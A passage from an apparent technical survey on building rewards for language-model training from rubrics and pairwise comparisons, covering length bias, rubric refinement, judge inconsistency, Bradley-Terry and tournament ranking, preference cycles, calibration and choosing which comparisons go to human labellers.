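On AlpacaEval, most of the improvement over the starting model disappears after a correction for length. The starting model won 30.0% of its comparisons, or 28.2% with the correction. Human-written rubrics raised the raw win rate to 46.4% but left the corrected rate almost unchanged at 28.0%. With the added criteria, the raw rate was 25 points above the starting model's, but the corrected rate was only about two points higher, at 30.4%. The policies therefore seem to have won mainly by writing more. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, where longer answers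 don't score higher, rose from 34.7% to 38.1%.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of the criteria in the rubric and others that the rubric omits. Let g be the direction in which the true reward would change the policy, and ĝ the direction that follows from the incomplete rubric. Then

‖g − ĝ‖ ≤ G · Σ |w_missing|

where G measures how strongly the probabilities of the policy's answers respond to changes in its parameters. Each true criterion that joins the rubric lowers this limit on the error. However, the result assumes that the new criteria belong to the true reward. It gives no protection against a criterion that sounds sensible and rewards the wrong thing.

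### Checking a rubric against known preferences

Checking a rubric against preference labels can reveal wrong criteria. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, gave a model a comparison pair and its label and had it write a rubric explaining the preference. A judge then applied the rubric to the same pair. If the judge disagreed with the label, the model revised the rubric and tried again, up to ten times.

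This produces many overlapping criteria, so the next step selects a small, varied set. Software converts each criterion into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how much ground n criteria cover together:

coverage = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

E is the matrix whose columns are the n vectors, and ε is a tolerance, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. If each vector has length one, a single criterion gives a coverage of 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves coverage at 0.80, and adding an unrelated criterion instead raises it to 1.10. The software repeatedly adds the criterion that raises coverage most and stops when the gains run out. In the main experiment, it stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria, which a model then grouped under five headings.

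With this rubric, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 74.37% to 80.91%. A Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.20%. Much of the performance comes from the underlying model, though, and a hand-written general prompt was enough to raise its accuracy to 78.93%. Across four test sets the average gain was 2.8 points, and an earlier method that extracts principles from preferences came within 0.2 points of the new one. The new method has the judge vote five times, which takes more compute than one pass through a reward model.

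Checking rubrics against the label as a model revised them improved accuracy on RM-Bench but made little difference on RewardBench 2, both tests for reward models. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, adding the check raised accuracy from 85.79% to 88.11% on RM-Bench and from 81.98% to 82.27% on RewardBench 2.

### Splitting broad criteria and removing bad ones

Many model-written criteria are so broad that nearly every decent answer meets them. "Explains the risks", for example, would not separate answers B and C in the ibuprofen example. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, refine such criteria in a loop:

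1. A model reads the prompt and eight sample answers and proposes criteria.
2. It splits any criterion that more than two of the eight answers meet into narrower ones.
3. It discards criteria that repeat others, and criteria that favour answers from a weak model (Llama3-8B) over answers from a strong one (GPT-4o).
4. It repeats the splitting and filtering until it has rejected 15 proposals.

The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. More criteria help only if their errors differ, which Shen and colleagues express as a limit on the chance of a wrong verdict. In simplified form:

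P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−½ · (wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw))

The vector w contains the weights, μ measures how strongly each criterion tends to favour the better answer, and Σ describes how the criteria's errors vary together. If k equally good criteria have equal weights, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the fraction in the formula grows in proportion to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, twenty criteria are equivalent to only 1.9 criteria with unrelated errors. Shen and colleagues therefore choose weights that correct for these correlations, which they can estimate without preference labels.

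On JudgeBench, the complete method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 73.3%. A rubric that GPT-4o wrote from the prompt alone lowered it to 42.9%, worse than guessing. Most of the gain came from showing the rubric writer sample answers, since a rubric then written in one pass reached 66.8%. The final weighting added about three points over equal weights, or roughly a dozen more correct judgments across the 350 pairs.

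The headline gain looks less impressive for two reasons. Half the sample answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than the judge. The method reached only 62.3% when all the samples came from GPT-4o. JudgeBench questions have correct answers, so the judge may have received some of Gemini's solutions through the criteria. The baseline also looks low, since Norman and colleagues measured 66.7% for GPT-4o on a JudgeBench set of the same size.

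The filter in step 3 is based on the assumption that a good criterion favours the stronger model, so it could discard a criterion that catches a fault typical of strong models, such as padding.

### Do people need to write the rubrics?

In the HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers trained a policy as well as human-written ones did (35.9% against 34.8%). But Rezaei and colleagues found that human-written rubrics beat o3-mini's on seven of nine measures, including the AlpacaEval win rate (46.4% against 39.5%). The o3-mini rubrics did better on GPQA-Diamond and the length-corrected AlpacaEval score, both by less than half a point. Some of the seven measures graded answers against human-written rubrics, which may favour a policy trained on rubrics in the same style.

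Access to expert knowledge may matter more than who writes the criteria. Without a reference answer, the model-written rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues scored 3.9 points lower, and changing the model that wrote them did not make up the difference. Rubrics written by GPT-4o reached 34.2%, and those written by the much smaller Qwen-7B reached 31.9%. Reference answers take expert work, so this approach reduces the human effort per prompt but does not remove it.

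Human labels may be easier to replace when a rubric is derived from preferences. Xie and colleagues derived one rubric from human preference labels and another from labels by GPT-4. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the human-derived rubric averaged 84.60% and the GPT-4-derived rubric averaged 84.42%. However, both datasets cover general conversation, and Xie and colleagues warn that such rubrics may miss what matters in specialised fields.

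### Small models as rubric judges

Small models are poor at picking the best of several answers, but they can check one narrow criterion more easily. Gunjal and colleagues had judges of different sizes score practitioner-approved answers and altered versions of them. Rubrics made every judge more accurate, and the smallest judges gained most. The test was biased in favour of any rubrics that the model wrote from those same approved answers. Rubrics written without a reference answer also helped, though less.

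Rubrics also helped in training. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with several different judges, and the policies scored between 0.250 and 0.279 with rubrics and between 0.220 and 0.254 with plain scores. The weakest judge, Qwen-7B-Instruct, gained the most from a rubric and nearly matched the larger ones. A developer with a good rubric can therefore use a smaller, cheaper judge, which matters when each prompt requires dozens of checks.

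Even when models check one criterion at a time, they make mistakes fairly often in expert subjects. Rezaei and colleagues collected human verdicts on each criterion for several answers to 1,000 prompts and compared them with various models' verdicts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.811 on general prompts and 0.768 on science and mathematics prompts. They chose GPT-4.1-mini for training to balance accuracy and cost.

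### Rubrics and comparisons on the same legal work

The studies so far compare rubrics with cruder ways of scoring or with judges that have no rubric. Yang and colleagues tested rubrics against comparisons, with lawyers as the judges. They took 30 tasks from a collection by the legal AI company Harvey, such as drafting a closing checklist or finding weaknesses in a motion. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, and other experts had reviewed it.

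Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 50 answers per task at each of three levels. Its instructions set six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness, all to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three against the rubric or compared them in pairs. The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

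| Measure | Rubrics | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, averaged over tasks | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Single judgments that favoured the higher level | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The two accuracy measures differ so much because the rank correlation pools the judgments of many lawyers, about 17 for each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer is right 67% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right more than 90% of the time. Even when averaged, the rubric scores put neighbouring levels in the intended order only 57% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance.

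One reason is that the criteria often failed to distinguish the answers. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on a single criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. The criteria mostly covered the right topics, since 80% of the items in a sample of five rubrics matched one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. But an item can check whether an answer covers a point without measuring how well the answer covers it.

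All eight AI judges showed the same pattern, recovering the intended order better with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, favoured the higher level 89.0% of the time when comparing and 46.5% when scoring. GPT-5.4's results show how negative criteria can cancel out the positive ones. From the lowest level to the highest, it awarded an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points but deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0, so the net scores barely differed (7.5, 7.6 and 7.3). Without the deductions, the share of tasks on which it ranked "excellent" above "intermediate" rose from 37% to 83%.

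### What the lawyers may have been rewarding

The intended order is only as reliable as the instructions that produced it, because nobody independently established that each "excellent" answer was better than the "good" one. An attorney with more than 30 years of experience reviewed the approach and found the variation realistic, but GPT-5.4 preferred "excellent" to "good" only 69 times out of 100. The instructions also raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real brief may be thorough but unclear.

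Length is a bigger problem, because the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the human comparisons. A judge that always chose the longer text would have scored almost perfectly, which makes the 89% from Claude Opus 4.8 hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length by regenerating the lower-level answers to be longer than the "excellent" ones. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 comparisons. They preferred the "excellent" answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the lengths were reversed.

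If reversing the lengths reverses only the effect of length, the two results can be split into an effect of length, L, and an effect of everything else, Q:

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L
0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for "excellent" answers is associated with length. If the answers were equally long, the lawyers would choose the "excellent" one about 57% of the time. That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, although the two figures cover different samples and length may have affected the rubric scores too. As with the news summaries, some of the length effect may not be bias, because the rewritten answers may have improved as they got longer.

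The trend by experience also raises the possibility that the most experienced lawyers valued something other than what the instructions had varied. Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice favoured the higher level in only 55.7% of their comparisons, against 74.6% for those with three years or less, though the junior group was tiny.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that comparisons are faster and more sensitive to differences between answers, but weaker evidence that they measure legal quality better. Yang and colleagues did not train a policy on either kind of judgment, and a different set of rubrics might have done better. A low rubric score also shows which requirement the answer missed, an advantage that the accuracy figures don't measure. Developers can combine the two methods by having judges consult a rubric while they compare answers.

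### When a long list makes judges lenient

A rubric's length can change how a judge applies each item. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 500 conversations, using 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published specification for how its models should behave. The judges assessed each conversation with all the rules in one prompt, and then with a separate prompt for each rule.

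An answer that breaks one rule breaks the set. With 1 for a violation, ½ for unsure and 0 for no violation, a consistent judge's verdict on the whole set should therefore equal its highest verdict on any single rule:

Y(all rules) = max_j Y(rule j)

The judges broke this equation in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when given two rules, and in 40% to 80% when given all 57. The verdict with the full list was almost always the more lenient one. In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the answer calls it generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the answer broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given all 57.

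When the judges had to give a verdict on every rule before the overall one, their overall verdict nearly always agreed with their verdicts on the rules, so they were not simply combining those verdicts wrongly. Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules received significantly different verdicts when judged in the long list than when judged alone. Many of the largest shifts concerned style, such as whether an answer was warm or concise, but some affected rules that OpenAI ranks highest, including one against acting outside an agreed scope.

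Longer lists produce more conflicts partly because each separate check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of separate checks, the chance of at least one false alarm over 57 checks is 1 − 0.98^57, or 68%. The separate checks would therefore often contradict a correct verdict on the full list. Liao and colleagues had no gold labels and measured only whether the verdicts conflict. Still, some of their published examples look like real violations that the judge missed when checking the full list. In one, GPT-OSS-120B approved an answer that urged a user who felt "a bit buzzed" to take over the driving from a drunker friend.

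How much a lenient judge harms training depends on whether its leniency varies between answers. GRPO uses only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so a judge that is equally lenient with all of them does little harm. This may be why Gunjal and colleagues got good results from showing the judge a whole rubric at once. Leniency is more harmful when it hides a serious fault in one of the answers, or when developers use the verdict to decide whether an answer passes.

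Prompting does not reliably fix the inconsistency. Requiring a verdict on every rule made three of the six judges more consistent and two less so. Liao and colleagues had more success training Gemma-4-31B to make its verdict on the full list match its verdicts on each rule alone, which cut inconsistency from 71% to 38% on new conversations. They also had a model rewrite the rules to remove ambiguity. The two best versions added explicit exceptions and an order of precedence, which made about a fifth of the conversations consistent but 4% newly inconsistent. Neither training nor rewriting eliminates the inconsistency, so developers may still want to use separate prompts for the few rules that an answer must never break, since this adds little cost.

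## Turning many comparisons into rankings and rewards

A comparison only shows which of two answers won, but GRPO needs a number for every answer. The simplest is the win rate, the share of an answer's comparisons that it won. Win rates work well when every pair of answers is compared equally often, but they can mislead when answers are compared against different opponents.

### Win rates and fitted strengths

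Suppose a judge compares four answers in only three pairings, three times each. A beats B, B beats C and D beats C, each in two of the three comparisons. A and D have the same win rate, 67%, but A was compared with B, which usually beats C, while D was compared only with C, the weakest of the four.

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model takes the opponents into account. The arithmetic is easiest with each strength written as a positive number p (the exponential of the earlier s). An answer with strength 4 then beats one with strength 2 in 4/(4 + 2) of their comparisons. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B, 2 for D and 1 for C reproduce all three results exactly. They also predict that A should beat D two times in three and should beat C four times in five, although the judge never compared those pairs.

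Software can find these strengths by starting every answer at 1 and repeatedly applying an update:

new p_i = wins of i / Σ_j [comparisons of i with j / (p_i + p_j)]

After one pass, A and D both have 1.33, B has 1.00 and C has 0.67. In the second pass, A rises to 1.56 while D stays at 1.33, because B is now rated a stronger opponent than C. Further passes bring the ratios of A, D, B and C to 4:2:2:1. A's lead over D is still an inference, and it depends entirely on the three comparisons between B and C.

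### Elo ratings and rankings of models

Elo ratings, which come from chess, express the same kind of strength on a scale where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On that scale A is 241 points above C. Elo differs from a Bradley-Terry fit in how it arrives at the numbers, because it changes two ratings after each comparison:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets the step size. If A, B and C all start at 1000 and K is 32, B ends at 1000.7 when A beats B and then B beats C, but at 999.3 when the same results arrive in the opposite order. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the results at once, so their order has no effect. Sequential updates suit chess players, whose strength changes over time, but an answer's text doesn't change.

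Developers use both methods to rank models as well as answers. Ranking answers to one prompt gives a training signal for that prompt, while ranking models pools results from many prompts. Some training methods, such as Arena Learning and Elo-Evolve, also use contests between models.

Unequal opponents are less of a problem on leaderboards where every model meets the same baseline, but the choice of baseline can affect the ranking. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found this with 20 models on AlpacaEval, in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley-Terry strengths raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%. They also devised a way to add a new model with fewer matches, by pairing it with models near its current estimated strength. On a leaderboard of 20, this takes five matches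 instead of 19, each covering the full set of prompts.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

Comparing every pair takes many judge calls when the number of answers, n, is large. These are the numbers of calls that four schedules need, with one call per comparison.

| Schedule | Comparisons | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 |
| Swiss tournament with log₂ n rounds | (n/2) · log₂ n | 12 | 32 |
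| Three anchor opponents | 3n − 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Three knockouts | 3(n − 1) | 21 | 45 |

Some developers have the judge compare every pair of answers. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe training an open NVIDIA model with a judge based on Qwen3-235B, which compared all pairs among 16 answers to each prompt. With 128 prompts per training step, that makes 15,360 comparisons per step and about 460,000 over the roughly 30 steps of this stage. The team says it compared every pair for the quality of the training signal.

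A Swiss tournament runs in rounds and pairs answers that have similar scores so far, since a lopsided match gives little information. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) estimates the information in a comparison as p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that one item wins. This value is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one item has a 90% chance of winning. The paper's method, Swiss InfoGain, chooses pairs with high values. In a simulation with 100 items, it used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairs with a Bradley-Terry fit needed more than 17,500 to do better.

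The simulated raters made only random errors, which probably makes the method look better than it is. Swiss InfoGain selects close pairs, on which real AI judges are least consistent. Swiss rounds also must run one after another, whereas a judge can compare random pairs all at once.

Developers can instead compare each new answer with a few reference answers, called anchors. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this mainly for mathematics, where software can check the final answer. If all eight solutions to a problem are right, or all are wrong, the checker gives them the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. Reasoning Arena sends only these groups to a judge, which compares the written reasoning in each new solution with that in the best, median and worst so far. This takes at most 18 comparisons for eight solutions.

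Because the solutions meet different opponents, Zhou and colleagues fit Bradley-Terry strengths instead of using win rates. They penalize extreme values because an unbeaten solution would otherwise have infinite strength. Across six tests of mathematics, science and code, the policy averaged 46.3 with the checker alone and 53.9 with the anchors. Comparing every pair gave 53.5, so using anchors reduced the number of comparisons without lowering the average. Scoring each solution separately reached 51.3, so most of the gain came from judging these groups at all.

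Knockout tournaments are another way to avoid comparing every pair. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used them to train a policy that writes long research reports. With eight reports, the judge picks winners from four pairs, then two, then one, which takes seven calls. Each win earns a point. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best report has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and scoring no points. The method therefore reshuffles the reports and repeats the knockout so that lucky and unlucky draws even out.

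After one pass through the training data (an epoch), the model trained with three knockout tournaments per prompt scored 6 points higher on Deep Research Bench, a test of research reports, than the model trained by comparing every pair. Its training also took 67.8 hours instead of 88.6 and used 21 judge calls per prompt instead of 28.

| Schedule | Judge calls per prompt | Hours | Score after one epoch | Score after two epochs |
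|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

The six-point lead is weak evidence that knockouts train better policies. A fourth knockout should make the rewards more accurate, but with it there was no lead after one epoch. After two epochs, three knockouts did worse than comparing every pair and four did better. Each result comes from a single training run, so much of the variation may be chance. Four knockouts used as many judge calls as comparing every pair and still finished 15 hours sooner, so fewer judge calls don't explain most of the time saved.

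### From rankings to rewards

Once the answers have a ranking, developers still have to decide how far apart the rewards should be. They can use the fitted strengths directly, or count how many other answers each one beat. The fitted strengths from the ibuprofen example show the difference once GRPO has centred and scaled the rewards within the group:

| Reward | C | B | D | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
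| Fitted strength | 1.4 | 1.0 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Fitted strength after GRPO's scaling | 1.05 | 0.75 | −0.30 | −1.50 |
| Number of answers beaten | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Number beaten after GRPO's scaling | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

With win counts, C's narrow lead over B matters as much as D's wide lead over A. GRPO then reinforces C three times as strongly as B, although the two are nearly tied. Fitted strengths preserve the size of the gaps, but the estimates are rough when each pair has only a few votes.

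Even so, win counts can work better than a judge's own scores. In *RRC* (ranking-based reward construction), Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models on the same 40,500 preference labels. One scored each answer, as in ordinary RLHF. The other, a generative judge, wrote out its reasoning and then named the better answer. The generative judge was clearly more accurate on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

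That advantage nearly disappeared in training when the reward was the judge's probability that the policy's answer was better than a single reference answer. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the policy scored 31.4% on AlpacaEval 2, against 30.5% with the ordinary reward model. Counting wins among the policy's own answers raised the score to 36.4%. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the policy scored 35.8% when the reward was a probability and 41.3% when it was based on wins against a set of anchors, with eight votes per comparison.

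Wang and colleagues explain that a judge that has already written its reasoning is often almost certain of its verdict. The probability is then close to 0 or 1 and gives little information about how much better one answer is. A count of wins against several opponents can take more values, but it also uses more comparisons per answer, and the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from the extra comparisons alone.

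Other evidence favours comparing answers over scoring them separately. In *CriterAlign* (2026), a judge using one rubric method correctly predicted which of two pieces of code people preferred 55.0% of the time when it applied each criterion to one piece at a time, and 61.8% of the time when it compared the two on each criterion.

*RankBuffer* (2026) ranks answers with little more computation than scoring them takes. For each prompt, the method stores earlier answers, called anchors, in order of quality, starting with four. The judge sees these anchors and places each new answer between two of them in a single call. If several new answers land in the same gap, the judge ranks them in another call. The method then converts the final order into evenly spaced rewards from −1 to 1. As the policy improves, the method adds the policy's answers as anchors and drops anchors that no longer have new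 answers near them.

The same paper compares several methods using the same policy, judge and number of training steps. One of these methods, ArenaRL, runs a knockout tournament seeded by an initial round of comparisons. The scores are averages over four tests of chat and writing.

| Reward | Judge calls | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, ordinary GRPO | 31,000 | 53.1 |
| Every pair, ranked by win rate | 103,000 | 56.4 |
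| Tournament-GRPO, three knockouts | 84,000 | 56.8 |
| RankBuffer | 37,000 | 57.3 |
| ArenaRL, each pair in both orders | 101,000 | 57.5 |
| RRC, every pair, number of wins | 104,000 | 57.7 |

Every ranking method in the table beat separate scoring by at least three points, but the differences among the ranking methods are too small to show which is best. Two of them compare every pair and differ mainly in how they convert wins into rewards, yet their scores are 1.3 points apart. Tournament-GRPO's lead over exhaustive comparison also shrank from six points to 0.4.

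RankBuffer's clearer advantage is that it used about a third of the calls and half the text of exhaustive comparison. Its first anchors came from a public collection of ranked answers, and the average fell to 55.3 when they came from the policy itself. The judge used in training also graded all four tests, so some of the gains may reflect that judge's preferences.

### When the verdicts form a cycle

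A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no ranking agrees with all three verdicts. Random verdicts would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible sets of outcomes are cycles. Xu and colleagues found cycles in 4% to 8.5% of cases with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, most often when the three models being compared were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles in 21% to 23% of cases, not much better than chance. Newer judges are not always more consistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 on long answers to questions.

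Cycles look more common when researchers count the groups of answers that contain at least one, rather than the share of triples that are cycles. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare ten answers to each problem and found at least one cycle in 64% of programming problems and 38% of mathematics problems. Ten answers contain 120 triples, so if 1% of triples were cycles, independently of one another, about 70% of problems would contain at least one.

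Position bias causes some of these cycles. A judge that always picks the first answer will produce a cycle if it sees A before B, B before C and C before A. When Zarei and colleagues kept only verdicts that stayed the same after the two summaries were swapped, at most 1.7% of the remaining triples were cycles. That filter probably also removed many close pairs, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are especially common among nearly equal alternatives.

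Cycles can also appear when comparisons mix several standards, each consistent on its own. Suppose a judge ranks three answers A-B-C a third of the time, B-C-A a third of the time and C-A-B the rest, perhaps because the weight it gives to accuracy, brevity and tone varies. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same strength, so the cycle doesn't show in the scores. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) instead fits several rankings at once.

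Developers who need a single ranking can remove the cycles with a graph. Each answer is a point, and each verdict is an arrow from winner to loser, weighted by its votes. Software then looks for the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose removal breaks every cycle. Suppose A beats B by 8 votes to 2, B beats C by 7 to 3, and C beats A by 6 to 4. The arrow from C to A has the smallest weight, and removing it leaves the ranking A, B, C. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same votes also puts A first, with 12 votes, but ties B and C at 9 each, even though B beat C directly.

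Finding the best set of arrows is too slow for large graphs, so programs approximate it. RRC accepts verdicts in order of margin, widest first, and skips any that would complete a cycle. *ELSPR* (2025) uses the same kind of graph to find contradictions in a judge's training data, by looking for groups of answers that are all connected by cycles.

Hu and colleagues tested whether removing cycles helps a judge choose the best of ten answers. With Qwen2-72B as the judge, accuracy on the programming test HumanEval rose from 61.0% to 68.9%, but the gains on the other four test sets were all below one point. Pooling the verdicts of three smaller judges gave an average of 54.9 across the five sets, and removing cycles from the pooled graph raised the average to 57.0.

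### No common scale across prompts

A ranking without cycles still only orders the answers to one prompt. Bradley-Terry strengths have no fixed zero, so a strength of 1.4 on the ibuprofen question cannot be compared with 1.4 on a question about tax law. Rewards based on rankings have the same limitation. In Reasoning Arena, the best of eight wrong solutions gets the same top reward as the best of eight right ones. Developers also cannot use such rewards to track progress, so Yang and colleagues used a separate test to measure how well their policies wrote.

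Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, address this problem for search engines, where a judge ranks documents by how well they answer a query. The judge first compares the documents for each query, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives each document a strength. It then answers five yes-or-no questions about every document, ranging from whether it is on topic to whether it treats the topic in depth. All queries share these questions, much as pupils at different schools might sit the same exam. Item response theory, a statistical method for scoring exams, gives the chance that document i passes criterion c for query j:

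P(pass) = sigmoid(γ_c · (τ_j · s_i + α_j − β_c))

Here s_i is the document's Bradley-Terry strength, β_c is the criterion's difficulty, and γ_c measures how sharply the criterion separates good documents from bad ones. For each query, τ_j rescales the strengths and α_j shifts them onto the shared scale. The criterion that a document must answer the query directly has a difficulty of 0.71, so a document with a calibrated strength of 0.71 has a 50% chance of passing it for any query.

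The stretching factor ranged from 0.86 to 2.72 across the middle 90% of queries in one collection, so the same gap in raw strength could mean a difference in relevance about three times as large for one query as for another. Schmidt and colleagues checked the results against grades from 46 people who saw neither the scores nor the existing labels. Calibration raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795, without changing the order of documents within any query. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) applies a similar idea to the aesthetic quality of images. It uses experts' comparisons to set the order and the ratings they agreed on to set the scale.

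Calibrating the strengths this way would make no difference to ordinary GRPO, which cancels any shift or stretch when it centres and scales the rewards within each group. It could help developers who compare answers across prompts, for example to drop prompts where every answer is poor or to find the pairs with the widest gaps for DPO. Schmidt and colleagues tested the method only on search results, and other tasks may need different criteria.

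## Choosing which comparisons go to people

A developer with N comparisons and a budget for n human labels has to choose which n comparisons people will label. The best choice is the set whose human labels most improve the model trained on the whole collection. The developer can't measure that improvement before collecting the labels, so routing methods estimate it from information available beforehand, such as the judge's confidence or the type of prompt.

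### What a human label is worth

Suppose the developer simply wants as many correct labels as possible. If the judge labels pair i correctly with probability a_i, and a person does so with probability h_i, then sending the pair to the person changes the expected number of correct labels by

gain_i = h_i − a_i

The developer should send people the n pairs with the largest gains, or fewer if some of those gains are negative. These are not always the pairs the judge gets wrong most often. If the judge is right 55% of the time on a near-tie and a person is right 60% of the time, the gain is 0.05. If the judge is right 70% of the time on a drug question and a pharmacist is right 95% of the time, the gain is 0.25.

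Choosing which comparisons go to people is an instance of "learning to defer", the problem of training a system to decide when to hand a case to an expert. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Differential Reasoning Router* that this research usually assumes a fixed model or a fixed expert. In a training loop, the policy and often the judge change every round, so the estimates of a_i go out of date. Correct labels also differ in value, because errors on easy pairs do the most damage in training.

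Developers may also have to choose what to ask people. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, consider a budget B that can buy comparisons of two AI outputs at a cost of 1 each, or full correct answers at a cost of ρ each:

ρ · n_answers + n_comparisons ≤ B

With a budget of 1,000 and ρ = 5, buying 100 correct answers leaves enough for 500 comparisons. Their method sets each item's probability of receiving either kind of label to make the final estimate as precise as possible. They prove that some correct answers are always necessary, and that comparisons are worth buying only if they provide enough information for their cost. The proof covers statistical estimates, such as how strongly hedging is associated with politeness in online requests, but not the training of reward models.

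### Four meanings of "hard"

Researchers often recommend sending people the hardest cases, but "hard" can mean that the judge is unsure, that several judges disagree, that a trained reward model contradicts the judge's label, or that people disagree. These groups overlap only partly.

The judge's uncertainty is the easiest signal to obtain. Developers can measure it from split votes, as in the ibuprofen example, or from the probability the judge assigns to its verdict. That probability is often too high. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, found that GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human majority on 72% of AlpacaEval pairs, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points. They reduced the difference to under 10 points by prompting the judge five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaging the results.

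Jung and colleagues then used human labels to decide how confident the judge must be for its verdict to be accepted. They started with a very strict threshold and lowered it step by step, using 500 comparisons that people had labelled. At each step they measured how often the accepted verdicts disagreed with people and calculated an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. For example, 10 disagreements among 200 accepted verdicts is a rate of 5%, but with 90% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 7.6%. They stopped lowering the threshold before this limit exceeded the target.

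On a set of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the method accepted 56% of the verdicts and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. Accepting every GPT-4-turbo verdict with a stated probability of at least 0.9 covered 90% of the pairs but met the target in only 42% of trials. The judges are old, but the procedure also works with newer ones. Its guarantee applies to accepted verdicts on average, so up to one accepted label in ten may still be wrong, and those errors may all be on the same kind of prompt. The guarantee also no longer holds when the policy writes answers unlike those in the calibration set.

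Disagreement between models can reveal errors that one model's confidence hides. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, select the pairs of answers, y₁ and y₂, on which two reward models, A and B, differ most:

discrepancy = |[A(y₁) − A(y₂)] − [B(y₁) − B(y₂)]|

Each reward model gives scores from 0 to 1. If A prefers y₁ by 0.6 and B prefers y₂ by 0.5, the discrepancy is 1.1, and a label will show which model is wrong. But if both prefer y₁, A by 0.9 and B by 0.1, the discrepancy is still 0.8, although both may be right.

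Luo and colleagues used the method to rank ten reward models with 450 comparisons instead of 10,000. They also fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 pairs selected this way, which raised its score on RewardBench 2 from 56.8% to 59.9%. They did not test whether 4,500 random pairs would have done as well. An AI judge supplied the labels, although it agreed with a panel of three researchers on 94.5% of 200 pairs.

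One more human label may add little when people disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The AI judge matched the raters 93% of the time on those items, using a two-way label, and did worse as human agreement fell. A router that selects comparisons the judge is likely to get wrong will therefore tend to pick ones people disagree on, where h_i is also low.

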